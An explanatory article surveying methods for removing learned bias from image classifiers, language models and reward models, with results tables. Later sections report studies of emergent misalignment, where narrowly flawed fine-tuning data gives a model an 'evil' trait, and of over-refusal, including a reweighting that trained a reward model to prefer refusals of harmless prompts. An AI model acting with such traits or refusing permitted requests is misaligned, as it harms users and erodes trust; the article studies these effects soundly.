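A briefly trained helper model relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many of the exceptions. Suppose it misclassifies 150 of the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds and 50 of the matching images, and each misclassified image counts *λ* = 20 times. The exceptions then count as 3,090 examples and the matching images as 5,505, which raises the exceptions' share of the training data from 5% to 36%.

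If the helper trains for too long, it may learn every image and leave an empty list. The developer has to tune how long it trains and the value of *λ* on a small validation set (examples held back from training) that does have group labels. Liu and colleagues found these labels essential. Across two image and two text datasets, their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

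### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of a biased network can be left unchanged. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of features, which its last layer combines into a score. They found that a classifier learns features of both the object and the background through ordinary training, so the bias may come only from how much weight the last layer gives to each.

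Suppose the network had just two features: "bird", which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and "background", which is +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". If ordinary training gives "bird" a weight of 1 and "background" a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. In a balanced dataset the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so refitting the weights on that dataset might change them to 2 and 0, and the same waterbird would score 2.

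To apply the repair, a developer freezes every layer except the last, runs a small group-balanced dataset through the network, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting features. The fit takes very little computing, and the rest of the network is already trained. But someone has to assemble the balanced data, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as a small dataset unaffected by the shortcut. Such data may be hard to find if nobody yet knows what the shortcut is.

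### How the scores compare

In May 2026, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, listed these worst-group accuracies for the three training methods:

| Method | Group labels needed for | Computing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | Up to two full runs | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | One full run | 91.4% | 88.9% |
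| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | Last layer only, on top of an existing model | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Although the comparison is recent, all six figures come from the 2022 work on last-layer retraining. The untreated scores listed beside them, 45.9% and 43.4%, are not a fair baseline. Vitry and colleagues measured the Waterbirds score on ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 used for the repaired models. For CelebA they used ResNet-50 but trained it on a sample chosen to strengthen the shortcut.

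The gain from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds depends heavily on the baseline. It appears to be 47 points compared with a ResNet-18, but is about 12 points compared with Fazla and Hashemi's untreated ResNet-50, which weighted the two kinds of bird equally and scored 81.2%.

Vitry and colleagues included the older methods as a comparison for their own patch, which looks for internal features that the network tends to rely on when it makes mistakes and suppresses them while the network is running. The patch requires no group labels or retraining. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, still far below the levels in the table. On a set of coloured digits, it often lowered worst-group accuracy.

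### Tracing bias to individual examples

The repairs so far treat every image in a group alike, except where they use the helper's list of mistakes. Data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. Measuring this directly would mean removing each example in turn, retraining the model and comparing the results, which would take 4,795 retraining runs for Waterbirds.

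Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained model. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, use this formula:

I(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*ℓ*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*)

It estimates how much the loss on example *z*′ would rise if training had left out example *z*. The gradient ∇*ℓ*(*z*) describes how the loss on *z* responds to small changes in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. A large positive value means that training on *z* helped the model with *z*′, and a negative value means that it made the model worse on *z*′.

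Self-influence is the special case in which *z* and *z*′ are the same example. Suppose a model consists of one number, its prediction of how many late deliveries any driver will make. Nine drivers made none and one made 10, so the model predicts the average, 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each driver is the prediction minus the true number, and *H* is 10, the number of drivers. The unusual driver's self-influence is (−9)²/10 = 8.1, and everyone else's is 1²/10 = 0.1. The formula only approximates the effect of removing an example. Without the unusual driver, the model would predict 0, and its loss on that driver would rise by 9.5, from 40.5 to 50.

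Developers with a clean validation set can use these scores to look for training examples whose removal would lower the loss on that set, then remove them. Datamodels are another way to find these examples. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. This measures the effect of the data more directly but requires far more training. For language models, the computation needed for attribution is a bigger obstacle, as discussed below.

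Self-influence needs no clean validation set, and researchers often use it to find mislabelled examples. Jung and colleagues tested whether it could also find the exceptions to a shortcut. On four image datasets, usually fewer than 25% of the examples it selected were exceptions. A waterbird on land still looks like a waterbird, so it conflicts less with the rest of the data than a mislabelled example does.

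The results improved when the scores were calculated after only five passes through the data, by which point the network had learned the shortcut but little else, and with a loss that made it rely on the shortcut even more. This was repeated with three differently initialised networks, and the biased model was briefly fine-tuned on the examples that scored high every time.

A high self-influence score can mean that an image is mislabeled or that it is a rare counterexample to the shortcut, such as a waterbird on land. A developer who deletes every high-scoring image to clean up the labels might also delete these counterexamples and strengthen the bias, so someone needs to look at the images first.

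### Selecting a smaller training set

Fazla and Hashemi's own method, from June 2026, is meant to find a less biased subset without group labels. It first trains a "shortcut model" for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, the program gives more weight to the images that are easiest for the model, which makes the model rely even more on backgrounds. A "bird model" then trains for the usual time, with the shortcut model's answers built into its loss so that learning the background again lowers the loss only a little.

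Each image gets two difficulty scores, its average training loss for the shortcut model and its average training loss for the bird model. The program selects images that were hard for the shortcut model, which are mostly exceptions, and fills the remaining places with matching images. If the subset is small, it chooses matching images that range from easy to hard for the bird model. An ordinary model then trains on the subset.

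Scoring takes 1.1 times as much computing as one ordinary training run, with 0.1 for the shortcut model and 1 for the bird model. Fazla and Hashemi then trained the final model for as many steps as a model trained on all the data, so the full procedure took about 2.1 runs. A developer who needs several models can reuse the subset. Subsets chosen with one type of network also improved worst-group accuracy in three other types, by 8 to 16 points on Waterbirds.

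Here are worst-group accuracies from their comparison, with subsets containing 10% of the data:

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes weighted equally | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Subsampling with group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
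| Selected subset, no group labels | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, the older methods still lead or tie. The four repairs are within 1.3 points of one another, and simple subsampling, which needs a group label for every training image, scores highest. Just Train Twice has fallen behind, at 86.0%. The new method scores highest on the other three datasets, although its lead over subsampling on UrbanCars is negligible. Fazla and Hashemi did not test CelebA, where group DRO and last-layer retraining have the highest of the scores above and are too close to rank.

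The new method's lead also depends on the size of the subset. With a subset of 20% of MetaShift, it scored 76.9%, while subsampling with group labels scored 80.8%. A developer without group labels could not directly tell which size works best.

### When balancing the data does not remove the bias

A dataset can contain equal numbers of two groups and still teach a classifier a shortcut. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* with 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. They made half of the photographs greyscale, so that five kinds of object were 95% colour and the other five were 95% greyscale. A network trained on this dataset classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly. A network trained only on greyscale images classified 93.0% correctly, because it had not learned to associate colour with particular objects. In the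 same way, a dataset with as many women as men could still teach a classifier to associate nurses with women if most of the nurses in it were women.

Wang and colleagues balanced colour and greyscale within each kind of object by showing the network the rarer images more often. Average accuracy over colour and greyscale tests rose only from 88.5% to 89.1%. Their bias measure, which is zero when the network predicts each kind of object equally often for colour and greyscale images, fell only from 0.074 to 0.066. Each kind of object had 250 images in its rarer form, so matching the 4,750 others meant repeating each rarer image about 19 times, which adds no new information. They also trained these networks from scratch, which may help explain why balancing helped so much less here than on Waterbirds.

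A change to the network worked better than the change to the data. Wang and colleagues gave the network separate output layers for colour and greyscale images and added the two sets of scores. Accuracy rose to 92.0% and the bias measure fell to 0.004.

Methods that rely on a helper model have a different weakness, because the helper may not make the same mistakes as the main model it is meant to improve. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) tested this on the text datasets MNLI and FEVER, with helpers that saw only part of the input or had limited capacity. In a third to a half of cases, the helper's behaviour did not predict the main model's, and the two often based their decisions on different parts of the text. Many repairs give less weight to examples that a helper can solve by a shortcut, which wastes good training data if the main model wasn't using the shortcut on them.

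Retraining can also reduce the number of biased decisions while making the worst ones worse. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied small neural networks that predict people's incomes or whether bank customers will subscribe to a service. They took one person's record, changed only protected attributes such as race and gender, and counted how many different bands the network's scores fell into. Each band was 5 percentage points wide, so a count of 20 means these attributes alone could move the person across the entire scale.

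The researchers searched for discriminatory records, added them to the training data and retrained 18 networks. A new search found fewer discriminatory records in 12 of the networks but more in the other six. The highest count for any one record fell in four networks, rose in six and stayed the same in eight, at least four of which were already at the maximum of 20. In one bank network, the number of discriminatory records fell from about 1,600 to 264, which would look like a success on its own, but the highest count rose from 6 to 9.

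In two-thirds of the networks, the best way to lower the highest count was to add rules that made the original network refuse certain inputs. This is a patch, and someone would still have to decide the refused cases by other means.

### When the features are at fault

Last-layer retraining seems to conflict with a result from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Zewe (2022), in *Injecting fairness into machine-learning models*, reports on work by Natalie Dullerud and colleagues on networks that turn photographs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar images. Companies often release such networks for others to adapt to tasks such as face recognition. When the researchers trained one on unbalanced data, the bias remained even after further training on a balanced dataset for the new task, with performance gaps of at least 20 percent, Dullerud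 told MIT News.

The results are compatible because last-layer retraining can only change how a network uses the features it already has. In Waterbirds, ordinary training had produced useful features for both birds and backgrounds, so retraining the last layer was enough. In the MIT case, the features themselves could be worse for the minority group. For example, a network might give different darker-skinned people nearly identical embeddings, and no choice of last-layer weights would then reliably tell them apart.

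The MIT result doesn't rule out that balanced data can help, because the researchers introduced the balanced dataset only after training the embeddings on unbalanced data. They reduced the gaps by changing how they trained the embeddings, so that similarity between faces depended less on skin tone. Retraining the whole network on balanced data could also produce better features, though the colour experiment shows that it might not.

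Some networks fall between these two cases because they compute a useful feature but lose it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that training a new classifier on selected features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. A developer with a small balanced dataset can therefore start with the repairs that need less computation, first refitting the last layer and then training a classifier on features from all the layers. If worst-group accuracy is still low on new images, the problem is probably in the features, and the developer will have to retrain more of the network.

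## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Most of a language model's features form during pretraining, so developers can change them by changing the pretraining text. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with a group term swapped. For example, given the sentence "The driver said he would finish his route," a program looks up each word in a list of pairs, such as he/she and father/mother, and adds the copy "The driver said she would finish her route." After the program has processed the whole corpus, "driver" appears with "he" and "she" equally often, even if the original text favored one. Some versions replace the original sentence with the swapped one, which keeps the corpus from growing.

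### Where swapping goes wrong

Even swapping pronouns requires a program to work out the grammar of each sentence, because "her" becomes "his" in "her route" but "him" in "I paid her". Languages with grammatical gender need far more changes. The Spanish for "the new driver is tired" is "el conductor nuevo está cansado" for a man and "la conductora nueva está cansada" for a woman, so every word changes except the verb. A program that swapped only the noun would add ungrammatical sentences to the corpus.

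Swapping names can create people who don't exist. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) paired common male names with female ones, including Timothy with Cynthia. They copied a sentence about the American treasury secretary Timothy Geithner, changing his name to "Cynthia Geithner" and "this guy" to "this feminine". Such swaps can also make sentences about past presidents and wars false.

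Swapping gendered words also causes problems in sentences about biology. For example, "The lady is pregnant" becomes "The man is pregnant". *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), which replaces gendered words with more neutral phrases, gives "She needs a gynecologist" as an example of a sentence in which the person's gender matters.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, measured how often swaps go wrong in real text. They compared simple swapping with a careful version that skips sentences containing a year or words such as "president" and "war". It also uses a language model to choose most of the new words and check the resulting sentence. One person judged 100 sentences for each method, counting a decision as correct if the program made a good swap or rightly left the sentence alone.

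The imbalance score in the table is zero when all groups are mentioned equally often. With two groups, it is the difference between either group's share of mentions and 50%. Words referring to women made up 28% of the gendered words in the original text, which gives a score of about 0.22.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences swapped | Imbalance score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 190,000 | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
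| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Simple | 18,000 | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Simple | 6,100 | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

The careful version was better on both counts for gender, but for age and religion it found so few acceptable swaps that the imbalance hardly changed. Görge and colleagues point out that a pronoun is often incidental, whereas writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters. The simple version replaced "Lutheran" with "satsangi", a Hindu term, in a description of a credit union, where it makes no sense.

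### A small stand-in for BERT

Researchers have to pretrain a new model on each version of the corpus to test whether augmentation works in pretraining. Trhlik and colleagues reduced the computing time by using BabyLMs, small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. The text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Pretraining their chosen model, LTG-Baseline, takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

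They first checked whether the small model responds to repairs as BERT does. They applied the same repairs to both pretrained models, such as removing gender information from the internal values or training further on swapped text, and recorded how much each repair changed the model's language ability and bias. They measured bias as the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, so the measure has the flaws of those tests. The changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.981.

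The correlation of 0.981 is less impressive than it looks because it is a canonical correlation, calculated using whichever mix of the ability and bias figures makes the two models agree best. With about eight repairs to compare, unrelated random numbers would produce a correlation of about 0.68 on average. A result of 0.981 would still be very unlikely by chance, but a result of 0.796 would not be, and that was the figure for LTG-BERT, a BabyLM with much longer training. The check also covered only repairs made after pretraining, so it is indirect evidence about changes to the pretraining text.

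The researchers then pretrained LTG-Baseline on several altered corpora. They compared all the models over the same 140,000 training steps, so a larger corpus did not mean more training.

One experiment used augmentation to balance gendered terms in a corpus that was 2.07% male terms and 1.03% female terms. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The model trained on the balanced corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up, and it was clearly less biased. This held across four random seeds.

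Enlarging a corpus by 59% with near-copies might itself change a model, so Trhlik and colleagues also trained a control on a corpus where the same number of randomly chosen sentences were duplicated unchanged. The control lost as much language ability, but its bias fell only a little. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from the swaps.

In a more thorough rewrite, a language model went through the corpus in short chunks and randomly changed the gender or race of the people mentioned, altering 85% of the chunks. This reduced bias more than augmentation did and slightly improved language ability. An earlier study found much the same with RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, using about 800 times as much computing.

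Toxicity was the other suspected cause of bias. Despite its child-friendly sources, 3.39% of the corpus's sentences were toxic or hateful according to automatic classifiers. The researchers tried three changes:

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the toxic sentences | Fell significantly | Fell slightly |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Fell less | Fell about as much |
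| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences | Fell a little | Rose slightly |

The control in the second row suggests that removing toxic text reduced the bias and that the smaller corpus reduced the model's ability. Trhlik and colleagues were surprised that rewriting achieved so little, and suggest that Llama may have added its own biases. Another possible reason is that they told Llama to keep each sentence's meaning, so stereotypes could survive in more polite wording.

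### How far the small model can be trusted

These experiments are more useful for choosing which repairs to try than for predicting how well those repairs will work in today's largest models. The 0.981 correlation is between a BabyLM and BERT, which was trained on about 3 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion, or 5,000 times as many. BERT and LTG-Baseline also learn by filling in blanks, while current chatbots generate text one token at a time.

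BabyLMs have learned too little for realistic tests, so the experiments can't show whether a repaired model would treat job applicants more fairly. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to explore possible repairs, then testing the promising ones on larger models. A 30-hour trial costs a developer of large models almost nothing, so by the earlier screening calculation, it would be worth running even if it were only slightly informative.

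### Retraining only the last part

A developer with saved checkpoints may not need to restart pretraining from scratch. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pythia* on four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They retrained each model from a checkpoint with 7% of pretraining left, or 21 billion tokens, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They also redid the last 21% of pretraining for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

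One of the tests was WinoBias, which measures how well a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about two occupations. A biased model does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job. The swap reduced this bias at every model size and reversed it in the largest model. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

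This result is encouraging for partial retraining, which here took about 7% of the compute of a full run. It also qualifies the finding that most bias forms early in pretraining, because text at the very end can still change an association that early text may have established.

However, the swap would be a poor repair. It went in only one direction, so the models finished training on text with almost no "he" in it, which probably explains why the largest one overshot. A developer would want a more balanced mix, but it may be hard to find through trial runs on small models because the same edit had a stronger effect on larger ones. Partial retraining also requires the model, the exact data order and the internal state of the training program.

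*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) applied a more selective swap near the start of pretraining. The researchers searched for documents mentioning occupations on which OLMo 2 showed a gender bias, and changed only the pronouns that matched the stereotype. They then retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. On WinoBias, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female occupations.

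Yahia and colleagues had found only that stereotypes correlate with which words appear together in a corpus. This experiment changed which words appear together and the bias changed too, so the link is at least partly causal. But words appearing together don't fully explain what models learn. In a similar experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues took a stretch of training and replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The models were still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than a simple guessing rule.

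Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, which made up 17% to 44% of the text. If stereotypes are as widely spread, removing one completely could require very large edits. The team measured the effects immediately after training on the altered text, so a bias might return as training continues on unedited text.

Even exact repeats of a stretch of training gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to small variations that arise when many processors share the work. They therefore ran each pronoun experiment three times.

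### Better text, uneven models

Görge and colleagues then tested whether their repaired text produced less biased models. They had swapped gender terms in a corpus of web pages, news and Wikipedia, and removed about 13,000 sentences with strongly worded gender stereotypes. The corpus resembles pretraining text, but pretraining large models on it would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned three existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

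They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unrepaired text. Many earlier studies lack this control and compare the repaired model only with the original, so they can't separate the effect of the repair from that of fine-tuning in general. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on unrepaired text | Fine-tuned on simple swaps | Fine-tuned on careful swaps |
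|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Gender bias on ambiguous BBQ questions (ideal 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Male words for stereotypically male jobs (ideal 50%) | 79% | 80% | 36% | 53% |
| Female words for stereotypically female jobs (ideal 50%) | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Common-sense test (higher is better) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

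Training on the unrepaired text reduced bias on the first two tests more than careful swapping did, so careful swapping's apparent improvement over the original model is not evidence that the repair helped. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, both repaired versions beat the unrepaired text on these tests. The researchers used a fixed random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

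The job tests, in which the model completes phrases such as "The nurse is a", show a clearer effect. Careful swapping, unlike unrepaired text, brought stereotypically male jobs close to an even split, but it also made stereotypically female jobs slightly more female than in the original model. The program had swapped only from male to female, because male terms were more common overall. This added women to sentences about engineers but no men to sentences about nurses. Improving a corpus's overall balance can therefore still strengthen a particular stereotype.

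Another reason for the gap between data and models is the small size of the fine-tuning set. It had 18.7 million tokens, about one for every 800,000 in Llama 3's pretraining. Deleting stereotypes from so little text doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining. Görge and colleagues think the model would need enough examples that contradict the stereotype. They also note that the tests measure different things, from hurtful completions to preferences between sentences, so one change to the data may not improve the results on all of them.

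Hossain and colleagues achieved much larger reductions in bias with a few thousand sentences. They continued training BERT on news sentences that contained both a gendered word and one of 60 occupations, along with copies in which the gendered words were swapped. For a typical occupation, the model initially gave one of "he" and "she" about 2.4 times the probability of the other, and the extra training reduced that ratio to about 1.06. The model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative hardly changed.

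Their success probably owes much to how closely the test matched the repair. They measured bias on the same 60 occupations and the same pronouns they had used to select the training sentences, and they trained a separate model for each pair of pronouns. They also did not train a control model on unswapped sentences. The result shows that a small, targeted dataset can change specific associations, but not that the model became less biased in general.

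### Filters that create a bias

Removing harmful material can unintentionally unbalance a dataset if the material is more common among examples of one group. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2022 with its image generator DALL-E 2. Women appeared less often after the company filtered sexual and violent images from the training data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of men and 1,000 of women. If a filter removes 50 images of men and 150 of women, women's share drops from 50% to 47%.

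OpenAI offset the change by reweighting the images that remained. In the example, weighting each image of a woman by 1,000/850 (1.18) and each image of a man by 1,000/950 (1.05) would restore the original balance. Reweighting can't restore the content of the removed images. If the filter wrongly removed most pictures of women at the beach, heavier weights on portraits would not replace them.

C4, a large corpus of web pages, excludes every page that contains a word from a blocklist of obscene terms. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. A filter that only matches single words can remove health advice for gay men along with pornography.

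Filters other than old blocklists also have this problem. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. One likely reason is that both attacks on these groups and defenses of them mention the groups by name. A developer who deletes toxic sentences, as Trhlik and colleagues did, should therefore count the mentions of each group before and after filtering.

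Filtering can also make a model harder to correct later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models pretrained on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the pretrained models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic language after pretraining, the models trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a certain proportion of 4chan text. The researchers' explanation is that training on more toxic examples gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress.

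This is consistent with the BabyLM result, because Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes in a model that had no later steering. Deleting toxic text may be the better choice for a developer who plans to release a pretrained model as it is. A developer who plans further training should compare filtered and unfiltered versions after that training, since the version that looks worse after pretraining may turn out better.

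## Experiments on fine-tuning data and reward models

Developers usually repair a chatbot's fine-tuning data before its pretraining data, because the later stages of training are much smaller. For example, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *BiasFreeBench* on 8,497 short examples, using two graphics cards. A team can read much of a dataset that size, and a failed repair wastes little computing. Some unwanted habits also begin in these later stages, including the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

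### Reweighting a reward model's data

Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and chatbots trained on their scores learn the same bias. The bias starts in the data, because the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets, and reward models exaggerate this mild imbalance. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove the bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model by reweighting its training data.

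Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

The researchers first measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model picks the correct answer from two. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In "Easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" ones the styles match, and in "Hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. This model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and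 42.4% on Hard, where random guessing would score about 50%.

The next step was to find out which of the 74,508 training pairs were responsible. The program generated many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. Some copies had an unusually low loss on a particular pair. If those copies also tended to have a low loss on Hard comparisons, then giving that pair more weight should help the model with Hard comparisons. The researchers call this measure a susceptibility:

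χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average loss on all pairs)

Each pair gets three values, χ_E, χ_N and χ_H, for the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. A negative value means extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then chose a target: raise the Easy loss by 2 units, lower the Normal loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 2. Aiming for a worse Easy score makes sense because the bias had been earning part of that score. Apart from a correction for overlap between the three measures, each pair's new weight is

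weight = 1 + constant × (2χ_E − χ_N − 2χ_H)

A pair that would make the model worse at Easy comparisons and better at Hard ones therefore gets more weight, and a pair with the opposite effects gets less. The formula gave a negative weight to 5.3% of the pairs, nearly 4,000. The program swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, so the repair also relabelled some of the data.

Finally, the researchers retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs. They also tried a finer target that treated five prompt types separately, for 15 measures instead of three. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

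| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 measures | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 measures | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three measures, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, shrinking the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Accuracy did not improve on Normal comparisons, where style can't help or mislead, so the model relied less on style but got no better at judging content.

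These averages combine very different results across subjects. On chat prompts, the repair raised Hard accuracy from 29.9% to 65.9%, nearly equal to Easy accuracy. On code, it raised Hard accuracy only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The repair also created a new problem with RM-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the correct answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected the 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Their average weight was only 0.27, and the program had swapped the answers in 27% of them, which trained the model to prefer refusals. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. The target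 with 15 measures avoided most of the drop without a manual fix, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target needed another training run. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the calculation alone would cost about $8,000. A developer can spread that cost over several models, because the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. They raised it by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. SteerRM, a patch that suppresses formatting features while a reward model runs, requires no retraining. It has raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, but was tested on other reward models.

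The result is somewhat circular, since the researchers used RM-Bench both to determine the weights and to measure the improvement. They also looked at RewardBench 2 when they chose their targets. All these figures describe the reward model's own choices, so they don't show how much less padding a chatbot would produce after training on its scores.

### Finding the responsible examples

A developer without a benchmark for an unwanted trait can look for the training examples that teach it. The influence functions described earlier estimate how each example affects one particular output, but in language models they often pick out examples that merely share words with that output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each example's effect on a direction in the model's internal values that represents the trait.

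The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning datasets, in each of which half the examples were ordinary and half were flawed. The flaws were objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow flaws can make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, removed some of them and retrained the model. Another language model then rated its answers from 0 to 100.

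Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every case. Training on those examples alone strengthened it, often beyond the level the full dataset produced. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and the selected examples gave roughly ten times that. This second test shows that the ranking found examples that cause the trait, whereas part of the improvement from removal might have come from training on less data.

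The method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, or 325 hours for a million. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the trait's direction, took 57 seconds, or about 16 hours for a million. It worked well when the flawed examples resembled the behaviour being tested. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the errors don't resemble evil behaviour.

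The simple method also did best on real data, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The smaller dataset may explain some of this difference, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. The trait was also very weak to begin with.

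### Rewriting instead of reweighting

Removing influential examples often works less well on ordinary fine-tuning data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which this was little better than removing examples at random. To test whether the rankings were wrong or reweighting was a poor use of them, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence and then treated those same examples in different ways.

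The main test was whether a model declines to guess when a question has no reliable answer, such as "When will AI take over the world?" In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing their answers had a strong effect. The models declined more often after training on answers that declined to guess, and less often after training on answers that guessed.

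They repeated the experiment in a 7-billion-parameter model, using refusals of dangerous requests. Higher scores in the table are better. The first two tests use harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak (harmful) | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of examples predicted to help | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
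| Delete examples predicted to harm | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to encourage refusal | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

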